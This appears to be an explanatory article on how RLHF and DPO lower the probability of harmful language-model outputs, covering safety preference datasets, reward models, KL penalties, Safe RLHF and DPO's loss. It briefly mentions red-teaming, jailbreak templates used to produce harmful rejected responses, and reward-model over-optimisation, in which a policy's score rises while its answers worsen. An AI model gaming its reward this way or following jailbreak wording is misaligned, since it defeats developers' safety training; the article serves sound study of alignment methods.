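# How RLHF and DPO Penalise Harmful Outputs, and Where They Fall Short When Such Outputs Are Rare

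## Background: preference data, harmful outputs and three kinds of rarity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) train a language model on comparisons. A person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same request. Training then makes the better kind of response more likely and the worse kind less likely. Developers use both methods to make chatbots more useful and to stop them from helping with crimes, writing abuse or giving dangerous advice. Training against harmful outputs requires examples of them, which can be rare in several ways.

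### The probability of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and everything written so far. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of a whole response as the product of these step-by-step probabilities. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. Any one exact wording is improbable, whether harmful or not. Safety therefore depends on the total probability of all the wordings that count as harmful. The harmful-output rate is this total averaged over a stated distribution of prompts, which is the probability that a response to a prompt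 drawn from that distribution is harmful. A response of normal length has too many possible wordings to add up, so researchers estimate the rate by sampling responses and counting the harmful ones.

Pretraining first sets the model's output probabilities by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, some of it toxic. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability, token by token, of good answers that developers have collected for a range of prompts. This is imitation, with no examples of answers to avoid, so a bad answer loses probability only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one or because the model generalises from the good answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) notes that supervised training can teach safety, but only as far as the demonstrations represent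 it.

### What RLHF and DPO do with a preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. In the version that *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes, a model writes both responses and a crowdworker supplies the label. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the user asks for help in becoming a serial killer. One response declines, and the other begins a list of requirements with careful planning. A rater judging harmlessness marks the refusal as *chosen* and the list as *rejected*, while a rater judging helpfulness does the reverse, so a label is hard to interpret without knowing which criterion the rater used.

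RLHF usually has three stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. Developers then train a separate reward model to score responses, so that the chosen response in each pair scores above the rejected one. In the last stage, the language model, now called the *policy*, writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A *KL penalty* discourages the policy from moving away from the *reference model*, a frozen copy made before this stage. Without the penalty, the policy would be more likely to learn to produce gibberish that happens to score well. A larger coefficient β makes the penalty stronger.

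Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO uses the same preference pairs and pursues the same objective as RLHF, but without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

The *negative examples*, the responses that training should make less likely, therefore come from different sources in the two methods. In DPO, the negative example is the rejected response, which is normally *off-policy*, meaning that it comes from a fixed dataset or another model. In RLHF, it is a below-average-scoring sample that is *on-policy*, meaning that the policy has just generated it. The rejected responses in an RLHF dataset affect the policy only through the scores of the reward model trained on them.

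The modern line of work begins with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents for video games and simulated robots. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2019. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published InstructGPT, which used it to make GPT-3 models follow instructions. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic included training for harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and noted that InstructGPT had not. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues released DPO in May 2023. Zephyr-β used it that October, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the later models that used DPO or a variant.

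Researchers who propose a new way of suppressing harmful outputs normally compare it with RLHF or DPO. They do so partly because these methods are established, and Srivastava and Aggarwal still describe RLHF as dominant for alignment. The comparison can also take little compute. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran all their experiments, including the standard DPO baseline, on a single graphics card. A more principled reason is that neither method in its standard form has a component that searches for harmful outputs, so a comparison with either can isolate what such a component adds. Zhao and colleagues compared their method, which deliberately draws low-reward samples, with two ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms. Kumar and colleagues kept the DPO loss and changed the order of the training pairs and the handling of the reference model.

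### How harmful responses get into the data

People who build safety datasets write prompts that are likely to elicit harmful responses, or have a model write them, rather than waiting for such responses to turn up in ordinary conversation. They then collect and compare the answers.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for helpful and harmless) is the older of the two public datasets that recur in this literature. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and showed them two possible responses at each turn. For the helpfulness part, workers asked for help with tasks and picked the more helpful response. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming), for instance by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response, from which the conversation continued. Training on the harmlessness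 data therefore treats the response they did not pick as the better one.

The data came in three batches:

- 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, from an early model
- 52,000 and 2,000, from a set-up that generated several candidate answers, most often 16, and used a preference model to select among them
- 22,000 and none, from models that had already been through RLHF

That makes about 162,000 comparisons, of which roughly 27% concern harm. Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what "harmful" meant, and found only about 63% agreement between workers and Anthropic's researchers. They also came to regret letting red-teaming conversations become more harmful as they went on. This explored bad behaviour thoroughly, but they believed it had made a helpful and harmless model harder to train. They advised others to have users pick the better response instead.

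The labels in HH-RLHF are purely relative. A worker who sees two polite refusals must still mark one as more harmful, unless the difference is so slight that the comparison is dropped from the data. The label doesn't show that both refusals were safe.

Anthropic's red-teaming data are also available as a separate collection. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it contains 38,961 attacks on four types of language model. Each entry is a multi-turn dialogue rather than a comparison, and the paper uses the collection to test models.

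PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, relies far more on models, which wrote 77.6% of its 44,600 prompts (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers drafted examples for each of 19 categories of harm, from insults to human trafficking, and had a model produce three new questions per request, in increasing order of severity. Versions of Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions then answered the prompts. The researchers made the sampling more random and kept answers that differed from one another, so that raters would have differences to compare.

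Unlike HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF has absolute labels. Human annotators working with an AI system marked each of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs as safe or unsafe, with the category of harm and one of three grades of severity. The dataset also has 166,800 comparisons, some with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness and some with a single overall ranking. However, papers use the name "PKU-SafeRLHF" for datasets of different sizes. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a release of over 300,000 pairs, and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* describes one of 83,400. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains on a subset of 10,000, along with HH-RLHF.

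Developers now also deliberately generate rejected responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes two ways to do this for harmful prompts. One is to wrap the prompt in a jailbreak template, which is wording that gets round a model's safety training. The other is to give the model the unmodified prompt and use a classifier to pick out the harmful answers. Safe responses become the chosen ones. For harmless prompts, a needless refusal becomes the rejected response, so that the reward model does not learn to favour refusing everything.

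### How many pairs contain one safe and one unsafe response

A pair shows the difference between safe and harmful responses most clearly when it contains one of each, but most pairs in these datasets do not. Dai and colleagues, whose work is a sibling project of PKU-SafeRLHF, trained a model in three rounds, collected new pairs in each round and had crowdworkers label every response. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to relabel 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. The table gives rounded shares calculated from their counts.

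| Pairs | Labels from | Both safe | One of each | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, round 1 (Dai and colleagues) | crowdworkers | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| Safe RLHF, round 2 | crowdworkers | 62% | 18% | 21% |
| Safe RLHF, round 3 | crowdworkers | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (Kumar and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 16% | 82% |
| HH-RLHF, single-turn | GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 10% | 5% |

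The 82% figure conflicts with the crowdworkers' labels, under which the both-unsafe share never exceeds 44%. A stricter judge or a different selection of pairs could explain the gap, so it is safer to read the figure as a finding about that judge and sample than as a property of PKU-SafeRLHF. The share of mixed pairs, in the middle column, varies less and is below a fifth in every row. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* reports a similar share, with 51,166 mixed pairs in its release of over 300,000, or about one in six.

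In a both-unsafe pair, the chosen response is harmful but less so than the rejected one. The ranking can still be correct, so Kumar and colleagues go too far in calling such labels effectively inverted, but DPO on such a pair does favour a harmful text over a worse one. In a both-safe pair, the rejected response is harmless, and penalising it teaches the model nothing about harm. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* reports that in preliminary experiments both kinds of pair made a safety reward model worse on its own test set, and the paper's final training data exclude them. Kumar and colleagues also kept only pairs in which a safe response was chosen over an unsafe one, which were 16% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8% of the HH-RLHF pairs.

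### Three kinds of rarity

"Harmful outputs are rare" can mean three different things.

*Data rarity* means that few responses in the preference data are harmful. Suppose a bank gathers 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies to its customers, and 30 of them include a reply that explains how to hide income from the tax office. Almost none of the pairs compare a lawful answer with an unlawful one, though many compare a clear answer with a muddled one. DPO then has few harmful negative examples, and a reward model has little data from which to learn to recognise harm.

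*Sampling rarity* means that few of the policy's own samples are harmful. For example, a chatbot asked which household cleaners produce a poisonous gas when mixed might give a safety warning 9,999 times out of 10,000 and instructions for making the gas on purpose once. If an RLHF run draws eight samples each time it uses this prompt, the instructions would appear in about one of every 1,250 uses.

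*Prompt rarity* means that few of the prompts a model receives elicit harmful outputs. For example, pupils usually ask a homework helper about fractions and essays, but very rarely, one asks how to read a classmate's private messages. Even if the model answers that question harmfully every time, an audit of a few thousand ordinary conversations would probably find no harmful answers.

A developer can face severe sampling rarity without data rarity. PKU-SafeRLHF contains many harmful answers, yet a policy that has already had safety training may hardly ever produce one like them. The two kinds of rarity become linked when developers draw new pairs from the model they are training. Over Dai and colleagues' three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the share of both-unsafe pairs in the fresh data fell from 44% to 6%. The safer model explains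 only part of the fall in both-unsafe pairs, because the researchers also changed the prompts. Between the first round and the third, they cut the safety prompts that the model still handled badly from 3,491 to 942 and added 636 from red-teaming.

Sampling rarity and prompt rarity multiply to give the harmful-output rate. If one prompt in a thousand can elicit harm, and the policy answers such a prompt harmfully once in a thousand samples, the overall rate is one in a million. The rate is the same if only one prompt in a million elicits harm but the policy fails on it every time. That second case is easy to train against once someone has found the prompt, because every sample is a negative example. When harmful samples are also rare, as in the first case, it takes about a thousand samples to get one negative example, even with the right prompts. Zhao and colleagues point out that deployment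 may involve billions of queries. At a rate of one in a million, each billion queries would produce about a thousand harmful responses.

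## Theory: how RLHF lowers the probability of a harmful output

RLHF acts on a harmful response through a single score from the reward model. A low score reduces the response's probability only through the updates made in the reinforcement-learning stage, and the KL penalty limits how far those updates can move the model.

### From preference pairs to scores

Developers often build the reward model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, by copying the supervised fine-tuned model and adding a layer that outputs the score, r. They then fit the scores to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

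P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, a rater has a 50% probability of preferring either one. A gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring response an 88% probability of being preferred, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from a simple assumption: the rater perceives each response's true score plus random noise, and picks the response whose perceived score is higher.

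The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. Minimising it raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the formula still gives to the wrong choice. This is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.12 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little to training.

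The gap between two responses' Bradley-Terry scores reflects how consistently raters prefer one, and doesn't directly measure how bad the other is. If 98% of raters reject a rude reply and 88% reject a subtly dangerous one, the rude reply ends up with the larger gap. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged. The scores therefore have no zero point that separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

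### The objective and its KL penalty

With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the objective of the reinforcement-learning stage is the average of r over the policy's own responses, minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those same responses. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, note that this amounts to maximising the average of an adjusted score:

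R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Once training has pushed any response, including a harmful one, below its reference probability, the logarithm is negative and the second term adds to the score. With β = 0.5, a response that has fallen to about 1/55 of its reference probability gets a bonus of 2, enough to cancel a reward gap of 2.

Developers accept this because, besides guarding against high-scoring gibberish, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, as Rafailov and colleagues explain. (Zhao and colleagues write the coefficient as 1/β, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty.)

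### How one sample changes the policy

The basic algorithm is REINFORCE. For each response y that the policy has written, it changes the model's parameters by an amount proportional to

(R(y) − b) × ∇log π(y)

The first factor is the *advantage*, where b is a baseline such as the average score for the prompt. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The update moves the parameters in that direction when the advantage is positive, making y more likely, and in the opposite direction when it is negative, making y less likely.

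Without a baseline, the sign of each update would depend on the arbitrary zero of the scores. If safe answers scored 5 and harmful ones 3, every update would push up the probability of the sampled response, but less strongly for harmful ones. Over enough samples the result would be the same as with a baseline, because probabilities sum to 1 and the stronger push on safe answers would lower the probability of harmful ones, but individual updates would be much noisier. Subtracting a baseline of about 5 gives a harmful sample an advantage of about −2, so its own update pushes its probability down.

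Algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepDiver* (2025) describes and uses to train a web-searching model, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

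Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt, three safe ones that score 1 and a harmful one that scores −1. RLOO gives the harmful response an advantage of −2 and each safe one +0.67, while GRPO gives −1.73 and +0.58. If the harmful response scored −19 instead, its RLOO advantage would be −20, but its GRPO advantage would still be −1.73, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the gap between the harmful score and the others. So when a group contains one harmful response and the rest score equally, GRPO's advantages don't reflect how harmful that response is, even if the reward model's scores do.

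The baseline can also cause training to reinforce a harmful response. If all four responses are harmful and score −3, −3, −3 and −1, the last one is above average, so both algorithms make it *more* likely. If all four have the same score, neither algorithm changes their probabilities.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in much of the early RLHF work, treats each token as a separate action and uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the baseline. It also clips its updates, based on the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the sample. If a token has a negative advantage, PPO stops pushing its probability down once this ratio falls below 1 − ε. Dai and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so if a harmful token started at a probability of 0.50, PPO would stop pushing it down once it fell below 0.45, until the policy wrote a new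 batch.

Clipping can limit how much an update suppresses a harmful output, but it rarely takes effect. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, it affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference to learning.

### Direct and indirect suppression

In all these algorithms, an update contains a term for a response only if the policy has just sampled it, a limitation that Zhao and colleagues take as their starting point. An update therefore directly lowers the probability of a harmful response only when the policy samples that response and it scores below the baseline.

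A harmful response that isn't sampled can still lose probability when other responses gain it, as in supervised fine-tuning. For example, a policy might give a clear safe answer 60% of the time, a muddled safe answer 39% of the time and a harmful answer 1% of the time. If training raises the clear answer to 80% and the other two keep their proportions, the harmful answer falls to 0.5%.

Penalising a clumsy but safe response can also make a harmful one more likely, because some of the probability it loses may go to the harmful one. If training instead halves the probability of the muddled answer to 19.5% and keeps the ratio between the other two the same, the probability of the harmful answer rises to 1.3%.

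The other indirect route is generalisation. A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so a penalty on one set of bomb-making instructions should also lower the probability of similar instructions that the policy didn't generate. This is probably why RLHF is useful for safety at all, since no training run could sample every harmful wording. But the formulas don't determine how far the effect spreads, so researchers have to measure it experimentally.

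### The best possible policy still produces harm

Suppose these difficulties vanished and training found the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective exactly. For a single prompt, the objective is the sum over all responses of

π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the bracket equals −β log[π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))]. Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution:

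p(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from p. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = p. The optimal policy is therefore p, the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β).

This optimum gives every harmful response a probability above zero, because the reference model gives every sequence of tokens some probability and the exponential of a finite score is always positive. At the optimum, the adjusted score R also equals β log Z for every response. Harmful samples therefore no longer score lower than other samples, and the average update is zero.

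*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the result in log-odds. For any two responses, the optimal policy's log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β.

If the reference model responds harmfully to a prompt with probability 0.01, its odds of harm are 1 to 99. If every harmful response scores 2 below every safe one and β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies these odds by e^−4, or about 0.018, which gives odds of about 1 to 5,400. A million responses to this prompt would still include about 185 harmful ones. The table shows how strongly this number depends on β.

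| β | Factor applied to the odds of harm | Harmful responses per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e^−2 | 1,365 |
| 0.5 | e^−4 | 185 |
| 0.25 | e^−8 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | e^−20 | 0.00002 |

A β of 0.1 is not unusual; Dai and colleagues used that value. At such settings the theoretical floor is too low for any developer to observe, so if an RLHF-trained model still misbehaves measurably, it has probably not reached the optimum, or its reward model scores some harmful outputs too highly. Lambert notes that many adaptations of RLHF code for training reasoning models drop the KL penalty. That removes the floor, but training still doesn't directly change the probability of a response that the policy doesn't sample.

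The reference model matters as much as β. Yang and colleagues show that if the reference model is sufficiently more likely to give the worse response than the better one, the optimal policy is also more likely to give it. Suppose a jailbreak makes the reference model answer harmfully 99% of the time. With the same gap of 2 and β = 0.5, the odds of a harmful answer fall from 99 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1, so even the optimal policy answers harmfully 64% of the time. Yang and colleagues regard this as a correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty rather than a failure of RLHF. For safety, the trade-off is unwelcome because it leaves the most harm on the prompts where the reference model was worst.

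### One combined score

Developers have to decide how harm enters the single score r. The simplest choice is to have raters mark the better response overall and to train one reward model on their labels. Dai and colleagues tried this as a comparison for their own method, Safe RLHF, using responses from its first round. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. The raters also found the overall judgement harder, and agreed on it 62% of the time, compared with 69% for helpfulness alone and 67% for safety alone.

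Developers can also train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then score each output as reward minus ν times cost, with ν fixed. Dai and colleagues tested seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100. With ν at 0.5 or below, or at 5 or above, training improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged this comparison, which used a model with 7 billion parameters, so it is modest evidence about today's much larger systems.

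### A separate constraint on average cost

Safe RLHF trains a reward model on rankings of helpfulness and a separate *cost model* on rankings of harm, in which the more harmful response of each pair gets the higher cost. The cost model's loss has an additional term that uses the raters' safe and unsafe labels to push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Zero then serves as a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe, which a plain Bradley-Terry score lacks. The rankings also matter. Harmlessness improved far less when Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost.

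Dai and colleagues maximised helpfulness while limiting the *average* cost of the policy's responses. They set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two. They would have preferred to require that *every* possible response have a cost of zero or less, but they judged this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise calls the problem hard to solve with neural networks.

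To enforce the limit, the algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training. λ grows while a moving average of the cost is above the limit and shrinks when the average drops below it, giving helpfulness more weight. For any given λ, the optimal policy has the same exponential form as before, with r replaced by the reward minus λ times the cost, and again no response reaches zero probability.

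A model can meet a limit on average cost while still producing some very harmful responses. Suppose 980 of 1,000 responses have a cost of −4 and the other 20 are very harmful, with a cost of +20. The average is −3.52, which satisfies a limit of −3. The very harmful share could rise to about 4% before the average reached the limit. If the safe responses had a cost of −8 instead, the permitted share would rise to almost 18%, even though making harmless responses more harmless benefits nobody.

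Rare harmful responses also have little effect on λ, whose automatic adjustment distinguishes Safe RLHF. If safe responses have a cost of −4, one response in 10,000 with a cost of +20 raises the average cost by only 0.0024. Training still discourages such responses, because λ stays above zero and a harmful sample gets a lower combined score.

Later methods try to fix the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the constraint on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs.

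### Penalties graded by severity

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the reward that OpenAI used in the safety training of GPT-5. For each safety-related prompt, one model rates how helpful the response is, from 0 to 1, and another rates how well it complies with OpenAI's content policy. Full compliance is rated 1, borderline or minor violations get intermediate values, and severe or definite violations get 0. The reward is the product of the two ratings.

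A safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 therefore gets a reward of 0.8. A more helpful answer (0.9) that is partly unsafe (0.5) gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Detailed instructions for a serious crime get 0, however helpful the user would find them.

Multiplying the ratings would give an unhelpful refusal 0, the same as the worst violation, so training would not favour the refusal over the violation. OpenAI's helpfulness rating avoids this by also giving credit for *indirect* helpfulness, such as explaining the refusal or suggesting a lawful alternative. On a request that the model must decline, the penalty for a harmful answer is effectively the credit that a good refusal would have earned.

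Also, the lowest possible score is zero, so a definite but limited violation can score the same as instructions for a mass-casualty weapon. The scheme distinguishes mild violations from serious ones, but not serious ones from catastrophic ones. The scores of a safe and a harmful response can differ by at most 1. Under the KL-penalised objective described above, a difference of 1 would reduce the odds of harm by a factor of at most 7.4 with β = 0.5, or about 22,000 with β = 0.1.

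Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and one trained with safe-completions. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and gave it their worst safety rating a third less often. An automated grader also rated its remaining failures as milder, although it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests. The two models also differed in their supervised fine-tuning, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the graded reward.

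### Why developers can't just raise the penalty

Scaling up every reward to penalise persistent harm more heavily also weakens the pull towards the reference model, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. The policy then drifts towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores are least reliable on such text. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call *reward-model over-optimisation*.

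Raising only the weight on harm avoids some of this drift but magnifies the cost model's mistakes. It also rewards tiny reductions in the cost of answers that were already safe, which the policy can easily achieve by refusing more often. This is consistent with Dai and colleagues' runs with ν at 5 or above, which over-optimised one goal at the expense of the other.

A heavier penalty also does not reduce harmful responses that the reward model scores as highly as safe ones. In the earlier example, the prompt had a 1% chance of a harmful response. If the reward model scores one in a hundred of those harmful responses as highly as a safe one, the optimum at β = 0.5 produces about 284 harmful responses per million, including 101 that the reward model mis-scored. Lowering β to 0.1 practically eliminates the other 183, but the 101 remain. Real error rates can be much higher than 1%. In Dai and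 colleagues' second and third rounds, the cost model's classification of responses as safe or unsafe was wrong about one time in seven.

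## Theory: how DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response

DPO applies the formula for RLHF's optimal policy in reverse. It treats the policy as already optimal for some reward, works out that reward from the policy's probabilities, and adjusts the policy until the reward agrees with the raters' labels.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

The optimal policy for a reward r gives a response y the probability π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

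r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains depends on a single quantity, the *margin* m:

m = log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))

The formula now gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). As in reward-model training, the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

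loss = −log σ(βm)

When training starts, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The code that Lambert reproduces computes the loss from only four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under each model. Because the reference model is frozen, developers can compute its two log-probabilities before training begins, which Lambert says halves peak memory use.

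Rafailov and colleagues call β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) the *implicit reward*. They prove that any reward function can be put in this form by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. DPO never computes the KL penalty. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference probabilities in the loss.

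### The gradient and its weight

For each pair, a step of gradient descent changes the policy's parameters by an amount proportional to

β × σ(−βm) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

The bracket is the direction that raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The label alone determines which response is raised and which is lowered, whereas RLHF uses a score and a baseline. The update acts on the log-probability of the whole rejected response, so it pushes down the probability of the harmless words as well as the harmful ones. If both responses open with the same words, the contributions from those words cancel.

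The factor σ(−βm) is a weight that both halves of the update share. It equals the probability that the formula still gives to the wrong ordering of the pair, and it shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 0.1:

| Margin | Change in the odds of chosen to rejected | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.5 |
| 20 | × 485 million | 0.12 |
| 50 | × 5 × 10²¹ | 0.007 |

These margins are less extreme than they look, because they add up over many tokens. If training raises the probability of each token in one 200-token response by about 5% and lowers the probability of each token in another by the same percentage, the margin reaches 20.

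Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version of the method without this weight could make the model degenerate. But the weight depends only on the margin, and a large margin doesn't imply that the rejected response has become improbable. Suppose a user asks whether to mix bleach and ammonia for a better clean. The rejected response is "Yes.", which the reference model gives with a probability of 13.5%, or e^−2. The chosen response is a paragraph of warnings whose exact wording has a probability of e^−60. If training raised the paragraph's probability to e^−10 and left that of "Yes." unchanged, the margin would be 50 and the penalty on "Yes." would have shrunk to about a seventy-fifth of its initial strength. The policy would still answer "Yes." 13.5% of the time. A real update would probably lower the probability of "Yes." too, but the loss doesn't require it.

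A larger β restrains a DPO policy by making the penalty fade at a smaller margin. With β = 0.5, the weight is down to 0.007 at a margin of 10, while with β = 0.01 it is still 0.38 at a margin of 50.

The margin also depends on the ratio by which a response's probability changes, rather than the absolute amount. Reducing a harmful response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a quadrillion increases the margin as much as reducing it from one in ten to one in ten thousand, although users would notice only the second change. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses that are improbable under the reference model.

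### The loss fixes only a difference

If the log-probabilities of both responses rise or fall by the same amount, the margin, and therefore the loss, stays the same. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this *likelihood underdetermination*. All four outcomes below have a margin of 20 and, at β = 0.1, a loss of 0.13.

| Change in log π(chosen) | Change in log π(rejected) |
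|---|---|
| +10 | −10 |
| 0 | −20 |
| −10 | −30 |
| +30 | +10 |

DPO's loss is the same for all four rows. The first is what a developer would want, but in the third the safe response has become about 22,000 times less likely, and in the last the harmful response has become about 22,000 times more likely.

In practice, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses often fall. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have already made both responses far more probable than meaningless text, so their probabilities tend to drop when further training disturbs what the model has learned. Once the margin is large, the weight is close to zero, and the loss does little to raise the chosen response's probability again. Lambert says that the practical effect of this fall is not well known, but that it may be one reason why methods that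 train on fresh samples can do better than DPO.

DPO can also lower the probability of a rejected response because of how the policy generalises. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a small case in which some responses never appear in the data and the policy can represent only a limited set of reward functions. When β is small enough, DPO extrapolates the wrong rewards to the missing responses, which makes both the chosen and rejected responses less probable than under the reference model.

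Guo and colleagues trace the underdetermination to the way developers estimate the loss. Averaged over all possible pairs, DPO's loss has the same gradient as a sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to its average win rate minus one half. The second is a regulariser that pulls the implicit rewards of any two responses towards each other and doesn't use the labels. If the regulariser covered every possible response, the optimum would determine absolute probabilities. All unlabelled responses would end at the same multiple, C, of their reference probability, with net winners above that multiple and net losers below it. Standard DPO evaluates the regulariser only on the labelled pairs, which determine the differences between responses' implicit rewards but not their absolute probabilities.

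The proposed remedy, PRO, makes the full regulariser practical to compute by treating all the unlabelled responses as one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no computation. The regulariser then limits how far the unlabelled responses' total probability can shift, but it still treats harmful and safe ones alike.

### When every label favours the safe response

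Safety labels can be very lopsided, since most raters would prefer a refusal to instructions for making a bomb. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 10 between two responses predicts 99.995% agreement, and unanimous agreement requires an infinite gap. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an infinite gap outweighs any finite KL penalty, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β.

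Small samples make the problem common. If 80% of raters would prefer response A to response B, three raters will all choose A about half the time, and with only one rating per pair, every pair looks unanimous.

The reward model in RLHF is trained on the same labels, but Azar and colleagues argue that in practice it underfits them. Developers regularise the reward model, so the gaps between its scores stay finite and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument, describing the learned reward function as an important source of regularisation.

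The infinite gap is a limit that no training run reaches. The gradient's weight shrinks as the margin grows, which slows further growth. If the gradient's effect on the margin otherwise stays constant, each doubling of the training time eventually adds only about 7 to the margin at β = 0.1. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore do much to limit the margin, a role the theory assigns to β. This fits Lambert's account of DPO's early history, in which developers had to discover that DPO needed surprisingly low learning rates.

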